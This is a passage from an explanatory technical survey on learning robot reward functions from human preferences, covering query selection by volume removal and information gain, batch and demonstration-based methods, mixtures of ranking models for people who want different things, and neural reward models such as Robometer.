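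1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the belief, using a random walk that visits probable weights more often (the Metropolis algorithm).
2. Search for the pair of motions whose comparison scores best on this sample.
3. Show the person both motions and record which one they prefer.
4. Multiply the probability of each weight vector by the chance it gave to that answer.

In step 2, this method builds both motions from scratch instead of picking each query from a fixed or sampled list, as earlier methods usually did. A simulator turns a starting state and a series of commands into a motion, so the learner can calculate how a small change in any command would affect the score and adjust the commands to raise it. The robot can perform every motion found this way, whereas the halfspace algorithms assume that the learner can invent any feature difference.

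The search also chooses the scenario, meaning where the car starts and how the other vehicles move. Both motions use the same scenario, so the person cannot prefer one just because it started in a better place.

The belief starts uniform over all weight vectors of length 1 or less. In the softmax model, this limit on length also limits how reliable the respondent can be. For the cup paths, no weight vector that short gives A more than an 80% chance of being chosen over B. An engineer can allow for more reliable respondents by measuring the features in smaller units, which makes the feature values larger. The examples below keep the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1).

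In driving simulations, the method approached the true weights faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not build them from scratch.

### Volume removal and its flaw

Step 4 multiplies every probability by a number below 1, so the probabilities then add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the volume removed, which is the score in step 2. It equals one minus the probability the learner gave to that answer beforehand, so surprising answers remove more. The answer isn't known in advance, so the learner picks the query whose more likely answer removes the most volume. The ideal query has a predicted 50% chance of each answer, because either one then removes half the volume.

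If the respondent never errs, this is bisection. If they do err, an answer can be unpredictable either because the candidate weights disagree about which motion is better or because they all agree that the two are about equally good.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that comparing two identical motions is an ideal query under volume removal. Every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance, so any answer halves every probability. Rescaling the total to 1 then restores the learner's original belief, so the learner has removed half the volume without learning anything. Selections have the same problem, since choosing among ten copies of one motion removes 90% of the volume.

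Ignoring errors from sampling and search, volume removal guarantees that a learner that picks the best query each time removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy, after ln(1/ε) times as many queries. For example, it removes at least 95% as much volume after about three times as many queries. But a robot that showed the same motion twice in every query would also satisfy this guarantee.

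The method worked in practice because its search makes small adjustments and stops at the first good query, which usually contains two different motions. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a better optimiser could therefore make the robot learn less. Even when the motions differ, they can be too similar for a person to tell apart. In one of their examples, a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

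### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* replaces volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The subtraction is the same one that gave 0.16 bits for comparing A with B.

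Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely, and the first motion has a 0.9 chance of winning under one and a 0.1 chance under the other. The learner's overall prediction is 0.5, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing the weights would reduce this to 0.47 bits in either case, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. Calculating the gain from the learner's belief about the weights gives the same result. Each vector starts at 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and either answer moves one to 90% and the other to 10%, which is 0.47 bits.

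| Query | First motion's chance under each candidate | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a copy of A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| Two motions that differ more | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| A query with a likely winner | 0.95 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.21 bits |

Volume removal scores the first three queries equally and ranks them above the fourth, even though the fourth is more informative than comparing A with B.

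Information gain also favours questions that people find easy to answer, without a separate term for ease. A query scores well when the candidate sets of weights predict different answers, but a person with any one of those sets would be sure of the answer. The learner estimates both scores from the same sample of weights, and the computing times are of the same order.

Both scores extend to selections from K motions, and Bıyık notes that volume removal works with every type of query in his thesis. But the search becomes much larger, since a library of 1,000 motions contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A third motion can also reduce the gain, as path C did earlier. The experiments in *Asking Easy Questions* used only pairs.

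### Tests with simulated and real respondents

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. For each task they simulated respondents with 100 random sets of weights and chose every query from 500,000 random pairs of motions. They measured the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when the directions match. The estimates improved faster with information gain in all four tasks.

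The simulated respondents also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random queries. Much of the difference in how easy the questions were therefore comes from volume removal choosing unusually hard ones.

Allowing the answer "about equal" helped both volume removal and information gain, though information gain still learned faster. With that answer available, identical motions are no longer an ideal query under volume removal. The researchers used the threshold model of ties with a threshold of 1. Under that model, someone who sees two identical motions says "about equal" only 46% of the time, which seems low for a real person.

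In the user study, 15 people judged motions in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 judged those of a physical Fetch arm. Each answered 30 queries, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information gain queries as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart.

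At the end, participants in the simulations compared two motions, each planned with the weights learned by one of the methods, and preferred the motion that used the weights from information gain. The researchers skipped this test on the physical arm because planning its motion took too much computation. They asked participants to rank the features at the start to encourage consistent answers. This may have made people behave more like the model than they otherwise would.

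### When to stop asking

Each query takes up a person's time, so *Asking Easy Questions* subtracts a penalty from each query's information gain and stops when the result is negative for even the best query. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, for example, the robot would still ask the person to compare A with B, which gains 0.16 bits, but would stop once the best remaining query offered 0.05 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues call this stopping rule optimal, but their proof compares stopping only with asking a list of queries fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each query after hearing the previous answer can sometimes do better by continuing.

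Suppose four sets of weights are equally likely. Two belong to people who care mainly about the cup and two to people who care mainly about the vase. One query identifies with 90% accuracy which kind of person is answering, so it provides 0.53 bits of information. Each of two follow-up queries distinguishes the two sets of weights for one kind of person but gets a 50/50 answer from the other kind, so it would provide 0.5 bits if asked first. If a query must provide more than 0.6 bits to be worth asking, the robot stops at once because no single query does. But the first query followed by the right follow-up would provide 0.53 + 0.90 = 1.43 bits, more than the 1.2 bits needed to justify asking both.

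The same difficulty affects the claim that choosing the best query each time is nearly as informative as planning the whole sequence, which the 2019 paper had proved. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) say in their later journal article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, that information gain has no such guarantee, because the property the guarantee requires holds only for queries that do not depend on earlier answers. They kept the stopping rule, which had worked well in simulation.

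### Looking for the best motion instead of the weights

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the weights equally, including uncertainty that doesn't affect what the robot will do. Suppose the weights (1, 2) and (1, 10) are equally likely. Comparing A with B provides 0.15 bits, almost as much as when the candidates are (1, 2) and (2, 1). But if the three cup paths are the only options, the robot should take path A under both (1, 2) and (1, 10), so those 0.15 bits don't help it choose.

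Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed maximum-regret querying, which avoids such questions. According to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for choosing preference queries, the method aims to find the best behaviour, not to learn the reward function. The learner looks for two plausible sets of weights where acting on the wrong set would lose the most return, plans the best motion for each, and shows the person those two motions.

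For the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1), the best motions are A and B respectively, and choosing the wrong one loses 1 either way. For (1, 2) and (1, 10), the best motion is A in both cases, so the regret is zero and the robot does not ask. If the robot could also perform a path three times as fast as B with no clearance, the difference between (1, 2) and (1, 10) would matter. Someone with weights (1, 2) would lose 1 if the robot took A, and someone with weights (1, 10) would lose 7 if it took the fast path.

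Whether maximum-regret querying is better than information gain depends on where the robot will work. A robot that always repeats the same task in the same place needs only the best motion for that place, but one that will meet new obstacles may later need distinctions that made no difference during training. Maximum-regret querying also requires planning a motion for each set of weights it considers, which can be slow for an arm with many joints.

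The *APReL* library can choose comparisons by maximum regret, volume removal, information gain or Thompson sampling. It also includes a method by Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer that adds a measure of disagreement to avoid pairs that look too similar.

Tuning an exoskeleton is close to an ordinary dueling bandit problem, because the options are gait settings and the wearer wants the best one. Bıyık and colleagues cite two methods that use pairwise comparisons in this way, CoSpar (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) and ROIAL (Li and colleagues, 2021). If the wearer compares each gait with the previous one, 30 gaits give 29 comparisons, while separate pairs would give only 15. An informative query can still be a bad choice if one of the gaits is uncomfortable, and information gain does not account for discomfort unless the engineer adds a penalty for it.

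### Batches that save computing time

Finding a good query can take longer than answering it. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that the 2017 method took 79 to 189 seconds to produce each query on five simulated tasks. Choosing ten queries at a time reduced this to about 4 to 6 seconds. For a session of 150 driving queries, the total time spent generating queries falls from 3.3 hours to 14 minutes.

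Part of that saving arises because the batch methods picked from 500,000 pairs of motions with precomputed features, while the 2017 method searched over all possible commands. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that choosing one query at a time would still be slower even with a prepared list, because the learner has to draw a new sample of weights after every answer.

The ten highest-scoring queries tend to be nearly identical, so a batch needs variety. The most successful of the four methods, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring queries. It finds the two whose feature differences are most alike, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

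In ten runs on a simple artificial system, choosing queries one at a time needed the fewest answers to reach a given accuracy. Successive elimination came next. Taking the top ten was the worst of the batch methods, though still better than random queries. In the lunar lander and tossing tasks, the one-at-a-time method did poorly, probably because its search got stuck on mediocre queries. The guarantee for batches of ten allows ten times as many queries as the one-at-a-time guarantee, because its proof assumes that nine of the ten remove no volume.

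These methods still score queries by how unpredictable the answer is, so they share volume removal's flaw of favoring questions that a person could easily answer either way. An engineer could score queries by information gain instead.

Ten people then answered 150 queries chosen by successive elimination. About 70 queries were enough to produce sensible driving, and about 100 to learn how someone wanted the ball tossed. Most participants wanted similar driving, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The estimates of these two people's weights remained less certain.

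### Starting from a demonstration

The first few queries mostly establish roughly what the person wants, and a demonstration can often do this faster. DemPref, the method from *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, uses demonstrations to form the initial belief and then refines it with queries. The initial probability of a weight vector w is proportional to

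exp(β w·f) × prior(w)

where f is the sum of the feature vectors of the demonstrated motions, and β measures how much to trust them. This is simpler than the softmax model of demonstrations, because it omits Z, the sum over all the other motions the person could have shown. It therefore favours weights that give the demonstrated motions a high return, even if the alternatives would have had returns just as high.

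Bıyık and colleagues measured how many queries a demonstration saves by simulating people with known weights. The "demonstrations" were motions that a planner had computed from those weights. The table shows how many volume-removal queries the learner needed to match its accuracy after one demonstration and ten queries:

| Task | With one demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
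| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Simulated Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the lander and, at first, for driving. On the Fetch arm, three were worse than one, because good demonstrations were harder to produce there and the learner became confident in the wrong weights.

In a study with a physical Fetch arm, 15 people taught the robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 queries. The researchers chose these numbers because the two systems learned about equally well with them from a simulated person. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and tested it in a changed scene.

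Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them wanted to use that system again. The robot that had learned only from demonstrations often did not reach for the goal, because it had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer in one of the test scenes. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, so the result partly reflects how hard it was to demonstrate the task.

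Participants did not rate DemPref as easier to use. Several complained about waiting for queries, which took about 45 seconds each to generate. One found the questions hard to judge, which is consistent with this study's use of volume removal.

Demonstrations should usually come before queries. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better queries once it has seen one. This assumes that people would demonstrate the task the same way before and after answering queries about it.

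### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Suppose someone likes the arm to move at speed 0.5 and dislikes both 0 and 1. If the return is a weighted sum of features and speed is the only feature, the return for speed 0.5 is always halfway between the returns for 0 and 1, so it cannot be higher than both. An engineer could add a feature for the distance from the ideal speed, but would have to know the ideal speed first.

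*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead models the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar motions probably have similar returns. A common choice sets the correlation between the returns at speeds x and x′ to exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ controls how quickly the correlation falls as the speeds move apart.

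With ℓ = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 for each return, the returns at speeds 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.95. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.33, so the person's answer would be nearly random whatever their tastes. For speeds 0.5 apart, the correlation is 0.25 and the standard deviation of the difference is 1.23. Choosing by information gain therefore starts with well-separated speeds, just as it avoids nearly identical trajectories when the reward is a weighted sum.

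Because of this flexibility, each answer gives little information about motions unlike the two in the query. Under a weighted sum, someone who likes speed at one clearance must like it at every clearance, but a Gaussian process needs answers at other clearances to establish this. Covering the range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.3 takes four points for one feature but 4⁵ = 1,024 for five, so a weighted sum may do better when answers are scarce, even if it is not exactly right.

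Neural networks are even more flexible, but computing information gain requires sampling plausible reward functions, which is difficult when each function has thousands of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that makes this sampling feasible for neural reward models and still chooses queries by information gain.

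### Changing the scene and the respondent model

Changing the robot's surroundings can allow useful comparisons that were impossible before. If the only fast path runs close to the vase, moving the vase would allow path D, which is fast and clear of obstacles. Comparing D with A then tests speed alone.

*CRED* uses this idea by sampling weights from the current belief, planning motions for them, and adjusting the environment so that the resulting query has high information gain. The 2017 method could already choose the starting state and the movements of other cars, and *CRED* applies the same principle to tasks such as navigation over different terrain. Because its motions would each be good under some plausible reward, the person is less likely to have to choose between two pointless ones.

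*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) revives the practice of building queries from scratch instead of picking them from a list. Its method, Info-Synth, uses a model of how reliably the respondent can answer each query, and aims for options that are neither too similar nor too distinct. One application is tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. The controller's settings, like an exoskeleton's gait, are continuous numbers, so there is no natural fixed list of options to choose from.

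*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) makes a stronger assumption about the respondent. For each query, it sets a parameter for which features the person will pay attention to, concentrating on features whose weights are still poorly specified. Maximising information gain then leads the robot to show motions that differ in those features.

This could reduce the number of questions needed, but a wrong assumption about attention would distort the estimated weights. Suppose the robot asks someone to compare A with B to learn about clearance, and assumes that they will ignore speed. A person with the weights (1, 0.5) would probably choose B because it is faster. The robot would take this as evidence that they prefer to pass close to obstacles, when they actually want some clearance. Keeping the speeds equal would avoid the problem, if the robot can do so.

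As in bisection, once the robot has nearly learned the weights, the useful queries compare paths that the person values almost equally. If only (1, 1.9) and (1, 2.1) remain plausible, comparing path A with a path of speed 2 and no clearance provides 0.002 bits. Easy questions are no longer informative at this stage, which is consistent with the finding in *Asking Easy Questions* that choosing queries by information gain prevents wrong answers mainly in the early queries.

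*Improving through Interaction* (2026) considers the user's experience at this stage. Near convergence, pure information gain selects motions that have equal returns under the current estimate, whether or not those returns are high. The robot's estimate keeps improving, but the person sees no progress. The paper's method, CMA-ES-IG, combines information gain with an evolutionary search that moves towards the motions people rank highest, so that successive queries show noticeably better behaviour. A low-regret bandit algorithm similarly aims to show better options as it learns. But some CMA-ES-IG queries will probably reveal less about the weights than the most informative ones available.

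## Rankings from people who want different things

The query methods in the last section assume that every answer reflects the same set of weights. That assumption fails when several people share a robot. It can even fail for one person. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry.

### One reward for everyone

Suppose half of the answers come from people who want a robot arm to move at its slowest speed, 0, and half from people who want its fastest, 1. Each person's return is −8 times the squared distance from their ideal speed, so everyone's return is −2 at half speed and −8 at the extreme they don't want. When asked to choose between half speed and the slowest speed, people who want the slowest choose it 88% of the time, but people who want the fastest choose half speed more than 99% of the time. Half speed therefore wins 56% of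 these comparisons and, by symmetry, 56% of those against the fastest speed.

A single reward fitted to the pooled answers ranks half speed highest, although it is nobody's first choice. This may be a fair compromise if the robot must behave the same way for everyone. If the robot could adapt to each person, the compromise would make everyone lose 2 unnecessarily.

### Two households with the same comparisons

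To adapt, the robot must first discover the groups, which comparisons may not reveal. In an example from Myers and colleagues, a Fetch robot must put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals. The middle one is for fruit, but it is full and the robot may knock something off. The bottom one has plenty of room but holds toys.

In one hypothetical household, half of the answers come from people whose returns for the top, middle and bottom shelves are 2, 1 and 0, and half from people whose returns are 0, 1 and 2. In a second household, the returns are 1, 2 and 0 for one half and 1, 0 and 2 for the other.

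In both households, every comparison splits 50/50 because the two halves lean in opposite directions by the same amount. Without a record of who gave which answer, a learner can't distinguish the two households from each other, or from one where nobody cares which shelf is used, however many comparisons it collects. But a robot that could serve each half separately should use the top and bottom shelves in the first household and the middle and bottom shelves in the second.

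Rankings do distinguish them:

| Order | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| Top, middle, bottom | 0.255 | 0.122 |
| Bottom, middle, top | 0.255 | 0.122 |
| Middle, top, bottom | 0.122 | 0.255 |
| Bottom, top, middle | 0.122 | 0.255 |
| Top, bottom, middle | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Middle, bottom, top | 0.122 | 0.122 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* why a learner gets more information from a ranking than from anonymous comparisons. All the preferences in one ranking come from the same person, whereas two anonymous comparisons may come from people in different groups.

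The problem remains when the options are described by features. If half of the answers come from people with one set of weights and half from people with exactly opposite weights, every comparison still splits evenly, whatever the features are.

### How many groups a ranking can reveal

A mixture of Plackett-Luce models has M groups, each with its own reward. Group m gives a share αₘ of the answers, and the shares add up to 1. The probability of a ranking is

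P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + α₂P₂(ranking) + … + α_M P_M(ranking)

where Pₘ is the Plackett-Luce probability under group m's reward. The learner has to estimate all the rewards and all the shares without seeing which group produced any answer.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, give a condition under which this is possible in principle. For rankings of K options, with K at least 6, the mixture is "generically identifiable" if

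M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial. With K = 6, (6 − 2)/2 = 2 and 2! = 2, so rankings of six options are enough for two groups. With K = 8 the limit is 3! = 6 groups, and with K = 10 it is 4! = 24. Zhao and colleagues proved this for rankings of all the options. Myers and colleagues extended it to a robot that shows K trajectories at a time from a larger library.

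The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhao and colleagues also prove that full rankings of just four options always identify two groups. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), Zhao and Xia show that some partial answers are also enough, while Zhang and colleagues settle the case of comparisons alone. For two groups, the results are:

| Answers | Can the learner identify both groups? |
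|---|---|
| Comparisons among three or four options | No |
| Comparisons among five or more options | Yes, apart from rare exceptions |
| Selections from sets of three, with at least four options | Yes, apart from rare exceptions |
| Selections from sets of two, three and four | Always |
| Rankings of the top three, with at least four options | Always |

The first row comes from comparing the number of unknowns with the number of pairs. Two groups with four options have seven unknowns (three differences in return for each group, and one share) but only six pairs. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. Learning from comparisons alone is therefore more feasible than the two households make it seem, because those examples require groups of exactly equal size with exactly opposite preferences.

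### What "generically identifiable" means

A mixture is identifiable if no other mixture gives the same probability to every possible answer. Adding a constant to one group's returns or swapping the groups' names doesn't count as a different mixture. Mixtures are generically identifiable if any exceptions have zero volume among all possible mixtures, so returns and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of producing an exception.

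In the definition, the learner has the exact value of every probability, as if it had unlimited answers. The definition doesn't specify how many answers are enough, and the number can be enormous near an exception. Suppose 55% of answers about five shelves come from people with returns of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the rest come from people with roughly the opposite returns. A single group with very weak preferences would produce almost the same results for all ten pairs, so telling the two cases apart would take well over 100,000 comparisons. A few dozen rankings would be enough, because the two opposed groups would put the third shelf between the first and the fifth about 51% of the time, and the single group only a third of the time.

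Identifiability also matters when interpreting the groups. Zhao and colleagues discuss an analysis by Gormley and Murphy, who fitted four groups to voters' rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Four groups are not always identifiable from rankings of five options, and the generic result requires at least six options. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the same votes equally well.

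### Learning several rewards from one robot's queries

Myers and colleagues turned the mixture into a method for robots. Each group's return is a weighted sum of features. The learner starts with a Gaussian prior over each group's weights and treats all possible shares as equally likely. It then chooses each ranking query as follows:

1. Draw 100 complete mixtures (all the weights and shares) from the belief given the answers so far.
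2. For any candidate set of six trajectories, simulate one ranking from each mixture and use these to estimate the information gain. This avoids going through all 720 possible orders for every mixture.
3. Search for a better set by swapping one trajectory at a time. At first the search often accepts swaps that lower the estimate, so that it doesn't get stuck too early (a method called simulated annealing).

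Step 1 is harder than with a single reward because the belief has several separate peaks. If one person prefers option 1 to option 2 and another prefers the reverse, the first group could hold either opinion, so two solutions are equally good. A single random walk may stay near one of them, so Myers and colleagues run 100 separate walks of 200 steps and keep only the last point of each.

They first simulated 100 pairs of people with different weights. Each pair answered 15 random ranking queries. The error in the weights fell when the learner fitted two rewards. When it fitted one, the typical error stayed roughly constant and the average error rose, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

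They then compared information gain with random queries and volume removal, using 75 simulated pairs. One measure was how well the learned mixture predicted answers to new queries:

| Task | Queries saved compared with random | Queries saved compared with volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | About 35% | About 60% |
| Fetch robot | About 25% | About 25% |

In the lunar lander task, volume removal did worse than choosing queries at random. Myers and colleagues suggest that this may be because it is known to favor similar options. Information gain gave more accurate weights for the lander, but the improvement was not significant for the Fetch robot, which had a library of only 351 trajectories. Policies trained on the learned lander rewards earned more reward when the queries were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random.

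### The two user studies

In the lunar lander study, 24 people ranked sets of six trajectories. Before each query they saw one of two instructions, "land softly on the landing pad" with probability 0.6 or "stay in the air as long as possible" with probability 0.4. The learner was not given the instructions, so it had to infer two goals from one person's rankings. Each participant answered 15 queries chosen by information gain and 15 random ones, in mixed order, then 10 more random queries that tested the learner's predictions. With information gain, the learner predicted as well after 9 or 10 queries as it did after 15 random ones, about 35% fewer.

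The Fetch study used 26 people in 13 pairs, who watched videos of the real robot placing the banana. The researchers explained the state of each shelf and said there was no single correct choice. For each query, they picked one member of the pair at random to answer, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Information gain learned faster early on, but both methods eventually predicted about equally well, and the saving was only about 10%. Myers and colleagues attribute this to an easier task with few differences between trajectories.

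The Fetch study is the better test of real disagreement, because its participants used their own preferences. The lander study tested whether the method could separate two goals the researchers had assigned. Both studies left out volume removal to keep the sessions short, so the evidence against using it for mixtures comes only from simulations.

Evidence that real answers require two rewards is also limited. Using the random queries from the user studies, Myers and colleagues compared the mixture with a single reward whose weights point in the direction of the summed features of everyone's first choices. In the lander task, the average log-likelihood of a test ranking was −5.91 for the mixture and −8.23 for the single reward, which is worse than the −6.58 from treating all 720 orders as equally likely. For the Fetch robot, the scores were −4.70 and −5.21, and the difference was not statistically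 significant. The single reward is a weak baseline because it ignores everything below first place and does not maximise the likelihood of the answers.

### Grouping users instead of answers

A company that sells robots usually knows which customer gave which answer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREC, a method that uses this information. PREC learns a small number of policies and assigns each user to one, because it is meant for devices such as medical exoskeletons, where validating a separate policy for every user to satisfy regulators would be costly.

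Users label single trajectory segments good or bad instead of ranking them. The method then works in four steps:

1. Train a neural network on everyone's trajectories, without the labels, to predict how the state changes after each action. Its internal description of states and actions becomes the input to every reward model.
2. Assign each user to the group whose reward best explains all of that user's labels, allowing for a fixed prior on each group.
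3. Retrain each group's reward on its members' labels, with everyone else's labels counting for 5% as much. This "leak" stops a small group from fitting its reward to a handful of people's mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train one policy for each group from recorded data.

Step 2 is powerful because it can combine all the labels from one user. If each of a user's 50 labels is on average only 1.2 times as likely under one reward as under another, together they favour the first by about 9,000 to 1. Knowing who gave each label also removes the need for rankings, because the labels are already grouped by user. Kim and colleagues prove that steps 2 and 3 never make the fit worse by their chosen measure, but this does not guarantee finding the right groups.

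The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, each of whom weighed three qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. With 50 or 100 error-free labels per user, dividing the users into three or five groups gave higher average satisfaction than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. It also gave higher satisfaction among the least satisfied 30% of users. These results largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

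One of the robots was also tested with different numbers of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, grouping generally did best, although a single shared policy served the least satisfied users about as well. With 500, separate policies gave the highest average satisfaction. Grouping is therefore most useful when each person gives few labels, but PREC has not yet been tested with real people.

### Who answered, and how many groups

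The two methods need different information and produce different things:

| | Myers and colleagues | PREC |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner knows about who answered | Nothing, but each ranking must reflect one reward | Which user gave each label |
| Someone with two goals | Can answer from either group | Belongs to one group |
| Number of groups | Fixed in advance, ideally to match the real number | Fixed in advance by how many policies the company can manage |
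| Result | A reward for each group and its share of answers | A reward and a policy for each group, with users assigned |

PREC would handle the lander study badly because it would assign each participant to one group even though everyone had two goals. The method of Myers and colleagues can represent both goals, but it does not identify which one a person has at the moment. To find out, the robot could ask for another ranking. In the first household, for example, someone who ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom is 20 times as likely to belong to the group that prefers the top shelf as to the other group.

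When the number of groups is unknown, Myers and colleagues suggest fitting mixtures of several sizes and comparing them. In a simulation with five groups, mixtures of three, five and seven rewards all predicted rankings much better than a single reward. Five and seven did best, so overestimating the number of groups did little harm there. Each query contained six trajectories, and for that size the theorem's guarantee covers only two groups, so the good predictions do not show that the learner had found the five true rewards.

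The right number of groups for PREC depends partly on cost. A company that can afford to validate only two policies may do best with two groups, even if its customers want five different things.

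## Neural reward models for robots

Most of the robot methods described so far start from features that an engineer wrote down, though PREC's rewards take their input from a neural network. Hand-written features work for something like the speed of a cup, but it is much harder to write a formula for how wrinkled a folded pair of shorts is or how hygienically a robot handled some toast. A neural network can instead take the robot's state or camera images as input and learn what to score from people's preferences.

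### What changes without hand-made features

A neural reward model needs more answers than a weighted sum of five features, which has only five unknown weights. Bıyık and Sadigh needed about 70 answers for sensible driving, while Christiano and colleagues' networks used between 700 and 5,500 per task. A network that starts from raw images has to learn what a drawer looks like as well as whether the person wants it open, so researchers often start from a network pretrained on large amounts of images and text.

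The learner also loses a reliable measure of its uncertainty, because the sampling used to estimate information gain is impractical for a network with billions of weights. The usual substitute is an ensemble of networks, like the three in the 2017 loop. The learner treats the reward as uncertain where their predictions differ.

Suppose three networks give the first clip in one query chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of winning, and all three give the first clip in another query a chance of 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both queries, so a learner that looks for the least predictable answer rates them equally. Volume removal has the same flaw. A learner that measures disagreement between the networks picks the first query. Neither rule helps when all three networks overrate a motion.

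Finally, a neural reward model gives the policy more errors to exploit. A reward based only on speed and clearance can weight them wrongly, but it cannot reward anything else. A network that takes images as input can give a high score to something irrelevant. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a physical arm. An existing reward model, RoboReward, often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success, so training reinforced the mistake.

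### From ranked demonstrations to ranked lists

In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from a handful of ranked demonstrations, none of which has to be good. It pairs up the demonstrations, cuts clips from both in each pair, and uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a network to score the better demonstration's clip higher. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs, and each pair provides many clips. Because the network learns what distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, a policy trained on its reward can outperform the best demonstration, as often happened in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. But the demonstrations provide no way to check whether the reward remains accurate for behavior better than the best of them.

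PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made the 2017 loop more efficient. The robot explores unfamiliar states before anyone answers a query, so that the first clips differ enough to be worth comparing. PEBBLE also updates the rewards of old experience, so it can reuse data that the reinforcement learning algorithms in the 2017 loop discarded. It uses an ensemble of reward models to choose queries, based either on how much the models disagree or on how unpredictable the answer is.

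SeqRank (2023) and LiRE (2024) build longer rankings from pairwise answers. SeqRank compares each new segment with the previous one or with the best so far. If C beats B and B has already beaten A, SeqRank adds "C over A" without asking. LiRE inserts each new segment into a ranked list by comparing it with the middle segment, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A list of 16 segments takes at most 49 comparisons to build and provides 120 pairs.

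These savings depend on accurate answers. Suppose a new segment is better than all 15 on LiRE's list, but the respondent mistakenly prefers the middle one. Even if every later answer is correct, the new segment ends up ninth, so one mistake produces eight wrong pairs.

### One reward model for many robots

T-REX, PEBBLE, SeqRank and LiRE train a new reward network for each task. Robometer is a single model for many tasks and kinds of robot. It takes a video and an instruction such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame. Liang and colleagues built it on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

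The usual way to train such a model is to take successful demonstrations and label progress by time, so that the halfway frame gets 0.5. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot might lift the marker, drop it and lift it again. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to predict which of two videos better carries out an instruction. Nobody had to judge these pairs, because the labels came from rules:

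- A successful demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task, and an attempt with a higher recorded progress score beats one with a lower score.
- A video of the task in the instruction beats a video of a different task.
- A video that runs forwards beats a version in which the robot appears to undo its progress.

To compare two videos, Robometer takes both together and predicts a winner without scoring each one, unlike the Bradley-Terry model. Both videos have eight frames, so Robometer cannot use length as a clue. The robot's reward is a separate prediction, an estimate of progress. The comparisons affect this estimate only indirectly, through the network that the two predictions mostly share.

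The training data contained over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new trajectories recorded at three institutions. They measured whether it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They also ran this kind of test in simulation, with versions of the model trained on a much smaller set of simulated attempts:

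| Training data | Tau on the new recordings | Tau in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.92 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.31 means 66%. On successful videos from the new recordings, the progress estimates rose with time almost equally well in all three cases. The comparisons mainly helped the model distinguish success from failure.

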